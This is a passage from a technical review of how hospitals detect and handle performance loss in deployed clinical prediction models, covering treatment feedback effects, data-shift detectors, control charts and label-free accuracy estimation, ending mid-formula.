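The 91% comes mostly from non-clinical data, so it doesn't estimate how many clinical models fail. Only four of the datasets came from a hospital, and the models used them to predict how long outpatients would wait for an examination. The others covered flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. Vela and colleagues also don't say how much the error had to grow to count as degradation, so the figure includes an unknown number of mild cases. However, they left out datasets with abrupt changes, which would probably have made the results worse.

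Different models can degrade very differently on the same data. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after about a year, while a linear regression stayed accurate. Some models' errors also rose and fell with the seasons, including those of models predicting hospital waiting times. A hospital that tests such a model only in spring may misjudge how it performs in winter.

### When clinicians act on a prediction

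Successful treatment after a prediction can make the model look less accurate, just as early antibiotics can make a correct sepsis alert look like a false alarm. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die without treatment. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment saves 40 of the 80.

| | Nobody acts on the model | Doctors treat flagged patients |
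|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 200 flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Deaths among the 800 not flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80/100 = 80% | 40/60 = 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 80/200 = 40% | 40/200 = 20% |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The model flagged the same people in both cases, and 40 of them survived because they were flagged. In the hospital's statistics, however, each of those 40 counts as a false alarm. A better treatment would make the model look even worse. If the treatment saved all 80, the only deaths would be among patients the model had not flagged, so sensitivity and positive predictive value would both be zero.

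This could explain some of the decline in Kopanitsa's study, since Systems A and B warn ward staff, who may then prevent what the model predicted. Kopanitsa did not examine how the warnings affected patients. For System A, even the direction of the effect is unclear, because the system predicts transfer to intensive care, and a warning could either lead to a transfer or prevent one.

### Retraining on treated patients

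Retraining on recent data, the natural response when a model's accuracy seems to have fallen, can make matters worse. In the example, 20% of the flagged patients died after treatment, instead of 40%. A new model trained on these records, without information about who received treatment, predicts a 20% risk of death for such patients, which is correct only as long as they keep getting the treatment.

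Suppose the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The retrained model puts these patients below the threshold, so they go untreated and 80 of them die. If the hospital retrains the model again on those deaths, the predicted risk goes back up to 40%, and the cycle can start over.

A very effective treatment could even lead the retrained model to rate the patients who are in most danger without treatment as the safest. If the treatment saved 78 of the 80, only 1% of the flagged patients would die, compared with 2.5% of the others. Adding treatment as an input doesn't fully solve the problem. If doctors treated every flagged patient, the model can't learn from the recent data what would happen to such patients if left untreated.

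Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York estimated the size of such effects in a 2023 simulation using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in one of three scenarios, a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. This comparison held sensitivity at 90%, HealthDay notes, so the retrained model raised more false alarms to keep catching nine in ten deaths.

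In another scenario, the hospital first used a model for acute kidney injury and then built one for mortality. The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity before anyone had acted on its predictions, because its training data already reflected how doctors had responded to the kidney model. When both models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

These figures come from a simulation, and the loss in a real hospital would depend on how often doctors follow the predictions and how well the treatments work. The second scenario is still worrying, because the developers of a new model may not know which older models influenced their data. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid calls this "a model-eat-model world" and recommends that health systems record which patients a prediction has affected. Without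 these records, developers can't distinguish patients who were never in danger from those an alert saved.

### Harmful models that stay accurate

A model can also harm patients while its measured accuracy stays the same or improves. The main example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) is a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. The model uses tumour growth rate and correctly predicts worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping.

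Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. The hospital then stops treating the fast-growing tumours, and only 20 of those patients survive six months. The AUROC rises to 0.71 because the model's prediction of poor survival for these patients is now more often correct. Anyone who looks only at the AUROC will think the model has improved, even though 20 more patients have died.

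For a simple case, van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUROC means harm and when it means benefit. They assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
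| Everyone | Only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The same fall in AUROC can therefore accompany benefit or harm to patients, depending on whom the hospital treated before. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models with a rising AUROC even when the treatment helped patients on average, and when its effect did not differ much between the two groups. Some of these models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC.

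Calibration gives no better assurance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, its use had no effect on outcomes. For each group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference. The earlier mortality example shows why. The model predicted a 40% risk for the flagged patients, and it could have remained calibrated only if 40% of them had still died, which would mean that the treatment saved no one. A model meant to improve treatment should lose calibration if it works. (This does not apply to a model that a hospital uses only to plan its beds, because nobody treats patients differently as a result.)

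Hospitals rarely meet the assumptions behind the table. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others before the hospital adopts a model, models use many features, and the mix of patients drifts at the same time. A hospital therefore can't use the table on its own to decide whether to keep a model.

Comparing death rates before and after the model's introduction is also unreliable, since other policies may have changed in the meantime. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which clinicians are randomly assigned to have access to the model or not. Both groups experience the same changes in codes, tests and treatments, so a difference in patient outcomes can be attributed to the model.

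## Detecting shift in incoming data before outcomes are known

Waiting for outcomes often delays the discovery that a model is failing, but the model's inputs are available immediately. A shift detector tests whether recent inputs, or the scores a model calculates from them, differ from older ones by more than chance would explain. Because it doesn't need outcomes, it can raise an alarm within days or weeks, but it can't determine whether the model has become less accurate.

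### The standard procedure

Most detectors follow a procedure that *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested in many variants. The hospital chooses a reference sample, usually from the data it used to validate the model, and a window of recent cases, such as last month's X-rays. A program reduces each case to a short list of numbers, because statistical tests work poorly on images with tens of thousands of pixels. A two-sample test then compares the lists from the two samples and produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. When the p-value falls below a preset level, usually 5%, the program raises an alarm.

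The test compares groups, so it can detect a change even when no single patient is unusual. For example, if the share of patients over 70 rises from 40% to 80%, a method that looks for unusual individuals will miss the change.

For health records with a few dozen variables, the program can use the raw values. For images, it usually needs an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers. A self-supervised encoder learns without diagnoses, for example by matching two altered copies of the same picture, so its numbers describe the image in general, including traces of the scanner and the patient's sex. Using the clinical model's own output, which already reduces each case to one score per diagnosis, takes the least extra computation.

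Every reduction discards information, and a shift that affects only the discarded part can't be detected. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this but suspect that such shifts are rare unless someone designs them. In their experiments on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, using a classifier's outputs as the reduction worked best overall. The results for medical images are more mixed.

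### Three two-sample tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one number at a time. For every value $z$, it takes the share of each sample at or below $z$, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

$$D=\max_z\,\lvert F_{\text{ref}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)\rvert.$$

If 70% of the old risk scores but only 58% of the new ones are at or below 20, $D$ is at least 0.12. When each case has several variables, the program tests each one separately, which raises the chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 34 variables, a p-value must be below about 0.0015 instead of 0.05, so small changes become harder to detect. Separate tests also can't detect a change in how variables combine. If fever and low blood pressure used to occur in the same patients and now occur in different ones, but each is as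 common as before, neither variable's distribution has changed.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole lists at once. It uses a kernel, a measure of similarity that is 1 for two identical cases and approaches 0 as they become more different. A common choice is $k(z,z')=e^{-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With $z_1,z_2$ for reference cases and $z'_1,z'_2$ for new ones,

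$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(z_1,z_2)]+E[k(z'_1,z'_2)]-2E[k(z_1,z'_1)].$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is calculated from three averages: the similarity between two old cases, between two new cases, and between an old case and a new one. The calculation adds the first two and subtracts twice the third. If nothing has changed, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. If they are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. To check whether this difference could be chance, the program pools all the cases, splits them at random many times and recalculates the MMD for each split. If only 1% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.01.

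The remaining option is to train a classifier on half of the data to tell old cases from new ones, then test it on the other half. If the two periods don't differ, the classifier can only guess, and will be right about half the time. If it is right for 280 of 500 test cases, the probability of doing that well by guessing is below 1%. This test can find subtle differences, but every window needs a new classifier.

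### Estimating prevalence from the model's outputs

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia model that normally flags about 0.1% of patients and in January suddenly flags 5%. They show how to estimate the real rate without any diagnoses, as long as only the prevalence has changed. In that case sensitivity ($Se$) and specificity ($Sp$) stay the same, so the flagged share $s$ depends only on the prevalence $\pi$:

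$$s=Se\,\pi+(1-Sp)(1-\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{s-(1-Sp)}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

The hospital knows the model's sensitivity ($Se$) and specificity ($Sp$) from validation and can count the share of patients it flags ($s$). A sepsis alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 17% of patients when the prevalence is 10%. If it now flags 11.4%, the prevalence has fallen to $(0.114-0.10)/0.70=2\%$. With more than two diagnoses, the same calculation uses a matrix of how often the model predicts each diagnosis for patients with each true diagnosis.

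This method, called black-box shift estimation, works even if the model is poorly calibrated. But the model must be better than guessing, because guessing gives $Se+Sp=1$ and the formula then divides by zero. The weaker the model, the more the formula magnifies chance variation in the flagged share. Even for the fairly good sepsis alert, chance typically shifts the flagged share among 1,000 patients by about 1 percentage point, which changes the estimated prevalence by about 1.4 points. The hospital therefore couldn't reliably distinguish a prevalence of 2% from one of 4%.

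The estimate is wrong if something other than prevalence has changed. Suppose prevalence is still 10%, but a new device lowers the alert's specificity from 90% to 85%. The alert now flags 21.5% of patients, and the formula, which still uses 90% specificity, gives a prevalence of 16%.

### Why outputs can miss a new scanner

A change in prevalence affects a model's outputs directly, because more sick patients mean more high scores. A new scanner may change thousands of pixels but barely affect the overall distribution of scores. It may also raise some patients' scores and lower others', so individual predictions get worse while the distribution looks the same.

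In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on Spanish chest X-rays. They simulated shifts by changing the mix of images in the new sample and repeated each test 200 times. The table gives the share of shifts detected with 1,000 new images.

| Detector | Pneumonia from 4% to 20% | Women from 51% to 25% | One scanner's share from 42% to 25% |
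|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model's outputs (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Self-supervised encoder (MMD) | 65% | 100% | 100% |

The 5% detection rate for the change in sex is no better than the false-alarm rate. A detector that combined both approaches found close to 100% of the shifts on average. The encoder had learned from ordinary photographs, not medical images, so a hospital wouldn't have to train its own.

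An alarm from this combined detector doesn't identify the kind of shift, which matters because a correction for changed prevalence can make calibration worse if the real cause is a scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore added these steps:

1. Estimate the prevalence in the new images from the model's outputs.
2. Resample the reference images so that they have the same prevalence.
3. Compare the encoder's numbers again. If the difference has disappeared, the cause is prevalence shift alone.
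4. If a difference remains, covariate shift is present, and the next step is to compare the model's outputs again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, prevalence has changed as well. Otherwise the cause is covariate shift alone.

With 500 new images, the method correctly identified 91% of pure prevalence shifts. Mixed shifts were harder to identify. In an earlier, longer version of the paper, Roschewitz and colleagues identified 85% of them with 1,000 images, and 77% when the Spanish X-rays combined a scanner change with a prevalence change.

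The first step is the weakest because a new scanner can distort the outputs that the method uses to estimate prevalence. One of the paper's reviewers similarly noted that, without labels, it is hard to tell a real change in prevalence from a model that works poorly on the new images. The simulations suggest that the method usually works despite this problem, but they cover only a few scanners and mixtures. The method also classifies both a new scanner and a new patient group as covariate shift, so staff still have to find the cause. It has no category for concept shift.

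### Detection while accuracy stays stable

The emergence of Covid-19 gave researchers a large natural shift to study. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from 78,542 patients at a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. Their model was built to detect 14 findings. The drift detector applied MMD to the model's outputs together with the numbers from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. It compared 500 images from each of two 30-day periods, which were separated by a 30-day gap.

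The detector raised alarms for the start and the end of the first Covid-19 wave, both with a delay, but the model's average AUROC hardly changed. Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that monitoring accuracy is a poor way to detect shift. For the same reason, an alarm does not reliably indicate that the model has become less accurate.

The stable AUROC doesn't prove that the model was safe, either. None of the 14 findings was Covid-19, so the AUROC couldn't show whether the model failed to recognise the new disease. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and a shift can affect that software too. When Kore and colleagues simulated a shift towards one hospital site, the scores averaged over findings changed by less than 3%, which hid larger changes in the scores for some individual findings.

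In other simulations, sensitivity depended heavily on which patients became more common. With 4,000 images in each sample, the detector raised an alarm when patients aged 18 to 35 made up an extra 5% of the new sample, but it took an extra 30% for patients over 65. This may be partly because the younger group was only 6% of the original patients, so the extra 5% nearly doubled its share, while the older group already made up 62%. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because increases in inpatients, the largest patient class, were easier to detect than increases in outpatients.

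### How many cases a test needs

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated how a manufacturer might monitor a product for shift after selling it. They used 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients in California and a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The model's sensitivity for cases that need a referral ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, so a change in the ethnic mix of patients could lower its overall sensitivity.

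One study compared a classifier trained to separate old images from new ones, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a trainable kernel, and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's outputs. The classifier did best overall. The table shows how often it detected each shift after training on 1,000 images from each period.

| The new images come only from | 50 new test images | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
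| Patients with other eye conditions | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The lowest usable quality grade | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Women | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The results for women match what false alarms alone would produce. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and the classifier needed 30,000 training images from each period to detect this shift 79% of the time. It needed only 150 images from each period to detect a shift to images too poor to interpret, which the reference sample didn't contain.

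These shifts are more extreme than most real ones, because every new image came from the chosen group. When Koch and colleagues made low-quality images somewhat more common, detection rates fell. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests were generally less sensitive than the classifier, but they matched it for patients with other eye conditions, and they need no training on new images.

The number of cases needed to detect a shift varies. Kore and colleagues didn't detect an increase in male patients with 500 X-rays per sample, even when they added an extra 50% of men. If about half of the original patients were men, that raised their share to roughly 75%. Roschewitz and colleagues detected sex shifts of about this size 85% of the time with only 250 new X-rays. The most likely reason is that their self-supervised encoder kept more information about the patient's sex than Kore and colleagues' autoencoder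 did.

### Health records from seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, applied similar methods to the records of 143,049 patients on general medicine wards between 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. It used 91 inputs, including laboratory results, transfusions and administrative details. Their shift detector applied MMD to the model's outputs because that combination had worked best on artificial shifts.

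MMD detected no shift when a model trained at academic hospitals was applied to community hospitals, but it did detect one when a model trained at community hospitals was applied to academic ones. MMD gives the same result whichever sample comes first, but the two results could differ because each comparison used the outputs of a different model. The academic hospitals also had 2.35 times as many patient encounters, so their model may have learned from a wider range of cases. Subasri and colleagues point to the larger share of nursing-home patients at community hospitals and to differences between city and suburb.

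The move from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07, but a summary measure of positive predictive value across thresholds fell by 0.26. The model ranked younger patients better on average, but its high-risk predictions for them were less often correct.

Changes in laboratory tests had varied effects. Two hospitals switched to high-sensitivity troponin tests, a change that can alter what a positive result means, and the detector raised no alarm. The model may have hardly relied on troponin, or the relation between troponin and death may have changed without altering the distribution of the scores. This detector couldn't have distinguished these explanations.

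At another hospital, doctors began ordering fewer tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and for D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. Both changes raised alarms and reduced accuracy for some groups. The AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. It fell by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for digestive disease and 0.11 for cancer after the D-dimer change. The size of these drops is uncertain because the published margins of error reflect variation across five retrainings of the network and don't account for the number of patients in each group.

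Subasri and colleagues also simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020, in which an alarm triggered retraining on recent patients. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged. The best version tested 1,000 encounters at a time, raised the alarm when the p-value fell below 0.01, and retrained the model on the previous 60 days of data. Although the alarm works without outcomes, the model cannot be retrained until they are known.

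The reported gain in AUROC over the unchanged model during the pandemic was 0.44, which is hard to believe. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to fall to 0.56 or lower, close to chance. In the main evaluation, its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the diagnostic groups that Subasri and colleagues highlighted. They also tried many settings, apparently on the same 18 months of data, which tends to make the best setting look better than it would on new data. The study supports using alarms to decide when to retrain, but its estimate of the benefit isn't reliable.

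### Harmless alarms and undetected harm

The main objection to these detectors is that they test whether the data have changed, not whether the change harms patients. Without outcomes, a detector can only test whether $P(X)$ has changed. If a new treatment halves every patient's risk of death but the mix of patients stays the same, no test of the model's inputs or outputs can reveal the change, however many patients it includes.

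Detectors can also raise false alarms. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data, and the detector flagged a harmless shift in a dataset on hospital readmission of diabetic patients. The paper proves that the change in accuracy depends on how many cases move into the region where the model makes mistakes, and a detector can't locate that region without labels.

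The paper's remedy was to raise an alarm only if the model's confidence in its predictions had also dropped. Across all the datasets, most of them not medical, this increased the share of harmless shifts that raised no alarm from 50% to 83%, while the share of harmful shifts detected fell from 80% to 77%. This is a good tradeoff, but it relies on the model becoming less confident when it becomes less accurate, and a model can remain confident even when its predictions are wrong.

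Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested the objection more directly on chest X-ray models. Just before its final step, each model represents an image as 1,024 numbers, from which it calculates 18 outputs. Many different sets of these numbers give the same outputs. The researchers altered the numbers without changing any of the 18 outputs, so the model's predictions stayed the same. A detector based on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while a detector based on five of the outputs raised none.

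They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring, adding noise and lowering contrast. The internal detector raised alarms for 97% of the altered sets and the output detector for 52%. They also tested whether any signal could predict the harm, which they measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The best predictor was how far the average predicted probability had moved. Its typical error was 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a guess based on the average harm from other alterations. Signals from the internal numbers did no better than that guess.

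These results support monitoring outputs if the concern is the accuracy of the probabilities. But an internal signal was the best predictor of loss of AUROC, and the average probability predicted it worse than the guess did. The alterations were artificial, and the two models had AUROCs of only 0.73 and 0.71 on these images. Two better models gave the same result in the test with unchanged outputs.

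An alarm is therefore a reason to check the model, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest starting with a small set of cases. The classifier that separates old cases from new ones can also rank the new cases by how typical they are of the change. Experts label only the highest-ranked cases and compare their answers with the model's. If the model is still right about these cases, the shift is probably harmless.

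### Windows and false alarms

A longer window contains more cases but delays the alarm. A department that takes 20 chest X-rays a day needs 25 days to collect 500 and more than six months to collect 4,000. A long window can also dilute a sudden change. If a hospital replaces its scanner ten days before the end of a 30-day window, only a third of the images come from the new machine. In the Toronto study, a comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier years detected no shift, but 14-day windows detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. Subasri and colleagues chose 14 days partly because the average hospital stay was just under two weeks.

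The choice of reference sample also affects which changes raise an alarm. Kore and colleagues compared each period with one shortly before it, which works well for detecting sudden changes. A slow drift could continue for years without raising an alarm, because each month closely resembles the last. Comparing new data with a fixed sample from the original validation would reveal the drift, but might also raise an alarm every flu season.

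At a 5% significance level, a detector that tests once a month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. A hospital that monitors 20 models this way should expect about 12 false alarms a year. A stricter level reduces that number but makes real shifts harder to detect. A larger sample makes real shifts easier to detect, including those too small to matter, but doesn't lower the false-alarm rate, which depends on the significance level.

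*AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing medical AI, applies Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to 34 variables and combines the results into a drift score. In a test on patients from two real hospitals, the score perfectly separated the second hospital from the first with batches of 100 patients. But at the alarm threshold chosen in advance, which produced no false alarms, the detector needed batches of at least 500 patients to catch every batch from the second hospital.

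Control charts can set the threshold more systematically. They plot a statistic over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a well-designed chart keeps false alarms below a chosen rate and raises real alarms as quickly as possible. The paper recommends involving the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians in the response to an alarm, so each false alarm takes up several people's time.

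Some charts avoid fixed windows. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* monitored commercial chest X-ray software with a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small differences between the expected and actual numbers of positive findings, so a slight but persistent excess eventually raises an alarm. The chart adjusts the expected numbers only for patients' age and sex, so sicker patients of the same age could trigger an alarm even if the software still works correctly.

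## Tracking accuracy when outcomes arrive late or are scarce

After a shift alarm, the direct way to find out whether the model has become less accurate is to compare its predictions with outcomes. This can take months. Suppose the sensitivity of a sepsis alert has fallen from 80% to 70%. Only patients with sepsis count towards sensitivity, and the hospital needs enough of them to tell a real fall from bad luck. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number is

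$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}+0.842\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}}{0.8-0.7}\right)^2\approx109,$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. If the hospital sees 50 patients a day and 2% of them develop sepsis, it gets one case a day. It therefore needs about 109 days, plus the time the outcomes take to appear. Over those 109 days the alert misses about 11 more patients than it would have before. A fall to 75% would take more than a year to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases.

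Extra false alarms show up much sooner. The same hospital sees 49 patients without sepsis a day, so it could detect a fall in specificity from 90% to 85% from about five days of data.

Late outcomes can also bias estimates of a model's accuracy. If a model predicts death within 30 days, the hospital learns of a death when it happens but has to wait 30 days to count a survivor. A hospital that scores outcomes as they arrive will overestimate the death rate, so it has to wait until 30 days have passed for the whole group. Treatment that prevents the predicted event also distorts the estimates, however long the hospital waits.

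Using a substitute for the real outcome can shorten the wait. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. The language model can extract the wrong diagnosis, and the radiologist may be wrong too. If the radiologist saw the imaging model's prediction before writing the report, the report may repeat the model's mistake.

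### Control charts

A fixed batch of outcomes can dilute a sudden change, just as a long window of input data can. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart updates after every case instead:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+W_t),\qquad W_t=\log\frac{P(\text{case } t\mid\text{model has got worse})}{P(\text{case } t\mid\text{model is unchanged})}.$$

The sum starts at zero and can't go below it, so a long period of good performance can't offset a later decline. In the sepsis example, each missed case adds $\log(0.3/0.2)=0.41$ and each detected case subtracts 0.13. The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit $h$.

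Surgical departments have long used these charts to monitor surgeons' results. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains that the limit determines two average run lengths, which are the average number of cases before an alarm when performance is normal and when it is poor. The first should be long and the second short. With $h=3$, the sepsis chart would take roughly 80 cases to detect the fall to 70%, and would raise a false alarm about once every 800 cases. At one case a day, that is a delay of nearly three months and a false alarm about every two years. The chart uses cases more efficiently than the batch test, but the delay still depends on how quickly they arrive.

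*KAISEN* (2026) presents a tool for auditing clinical risk models and tests three limits in 48 simulated runs covering 16 diseases. Each run includes an artificial shift halfway through.

| Limit, in standard deviations | Shifts detected | Median delay when detected | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 0 windows | 11 of 48 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 1 window | 5 of 48 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2 windows | 3 of 48 |

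The strictest limit looks like the best choice here because it removed most of the false alarms and missed only three more shifts. But each window held 1,200 cases, so a hospital with 50 patients a day would take 48 days to fill two windows.

A CUSUM chart can also monitor calibration. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, built one that tests, for example, whether the real odds have become twice the predicted odds. A patient with a predicted risk of 2% who develops the condition adds 0.67 to the chart's running sum, and one who doesn't subtracts 0.02. In their simulations, the chart raised an alarm after 37 cases on average when the odds had doubled, and after 234 when the model was still calibrated. But the simulated predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A patient with a 2% risk provides only about an eighth as much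 evidence of doubled odds as a patient with a 50% risk, so a sepsis chart would need many more patients.

These charts assume that cases are independent and that the hospital knows how well the model performed at the start. Hospital data violate the first assumption more often. If a model scores the same patient every 15 minutes and the chart counts each score as a new case, one unusual patient can trigger an alarm.

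### Checking continually without more false alarms

Testing outcomes repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, as it does with input data. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) found that testing ten times at the 5% level produced a false alarm 21% of the time. Testing at the 0.5% level each time reduced the rate to 3%. This correction works only if the hospital fixes the number of tests in advance.

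Sequential tests allow any number of looks. One such test, which Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022, calculates a lower bound $L_t$ on the model's average error since deployment and an upper bound $U_0$ on its original error. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t>U_0+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase in error that the hospital will tolerate. The lower bound is wide enough to hold at every time point simultaneously, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, even if staff check every day for years.

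This guarantee makes detection slower. Averaging all results since deployment also slows detection, because good early results can hide a later decline. If a model has a 10% error rate for 200 days and then a 20% error rate, its average takes another 200 days to reach 15%. A hospital could restart the average every few months, but each restart creates another chance of a false alarm.

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring with explicit limits on error rates should be standard for clinical AI. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose that a hospital first test whether the data have changed, and then whether performance $M$ has fallen by more than a margin $\tau$ chosen beforehand:

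$$H_0: M_{\text{old}}-M_{\text{new}}\le\tau,\qquad H_1: M_{\text{old}}-M_{\text{new}}>\tau.$$

If it has, staff identify the patients most affected and collect outcomes from them to recalibrate the model.

The argument for known error rates is sound, because a hospital can't interpret an alarm without knowing how often it would occur by chance. But the test assumes the model is acceptable unless there is strong evidence against it, so a decline can easily go undetected when outcomes are scarce. With only 30 sepsis cases, a 5% test would miss a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% more often than not. A hospital could instead require evidence that performance is still adequate, but a small hospital might then have to switch off a good model because it has too few cases to provide that evidence.

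Dolin and colleagues reject a rival method partly because clinical data are correlated over time, within sites and through treatment. Their own tests assume that cases within each period are independent, which the same correlations can violate.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Developers can estimate a model's accuracy from its own probabilities, without waiting for outcomes. If the model gives its chosen answers an average probability of 90%, and those probabilities are calibrated, about 90% of the answers are right. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so developers correct the estimate with labelled validation data. One common correction uses a confidence threshold. If the model was right on 85% of the validation images, the developer finds the confidence level that 85% of those images exceed. If only 70% of new images exceed that level, the model's estimated accuracy on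 them is 70%.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, improved on these methods by correcting the confidence separately for each diagnosis. This matters when one diagnosis is rare, because models tend to be overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones. The researchers tested four correction methods on three image-classification tasks, including classifying skin lesions in seven datasets from outside the training data.

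| Measure | Average error, one correction for all classes | Average error, separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 points | 5.8 points |
| AUROC | 9.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Sensitivity | 20.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Positive predictive value | 31.2 points | 27.0 points |

The best of the four methods estimated accuracy to within 2.9 points on average. But accuracy is a poor measure for rare conditions, because a sepsis model that never raises an alert is 98% accurate if 2% of patients have sepsis. Sensitivity matters more, and an average error of 15 points is larger than the 10-point fall the hospital wants to detect. Of the 197 shifts in the experiment, 190 were artificial alterations of small everyday photographs, so the results for real changes in hospitals could be better or worse.

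Estimating accuracy from a model's own confidence fails when the shift makes that confidence wrong. For a risk score, the estimated sensitivity is the sum of the predicted risks of flagged patients divided by the sum for all patients. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 114 of 1,000 patients, whose predicted risks add up to 16 cases, and the risks of the other 886 add up to 4. The estimated sensitivity is 16/20, or 80%. If a new infection doubles the real risk of the unflagged patients without changing their recorded data, 8 of them develop sepsis. The real sensitivity falls to 16/24, or 67%, but the estimate stays at 80%.

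*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) states that nobody can estimate accuracy on unlabelled data without assuming something about the shift. Estimators based on confidence assume that calibration holds under the shift, and better calibration on old data can't guarantee that. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which calibration got worse under shift even where accuracy partly held up. The assumption is hard to defend in hospitals, where new treatments and coding rules change the risk that the same inputs imply.

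### Correcting predicted labels with real ones

A small number of real labels can correct the error in a large number of predicted ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine this idea with the sequential test described above. A second model predicts labels $\tilde y$ for $N$ unlabelled cases, and experts provide true labels $y$ for $n$ others. The estimated error of the deployed model $f$ is

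$$\hat R=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j\big)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)-\eta\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big)\Big],$$

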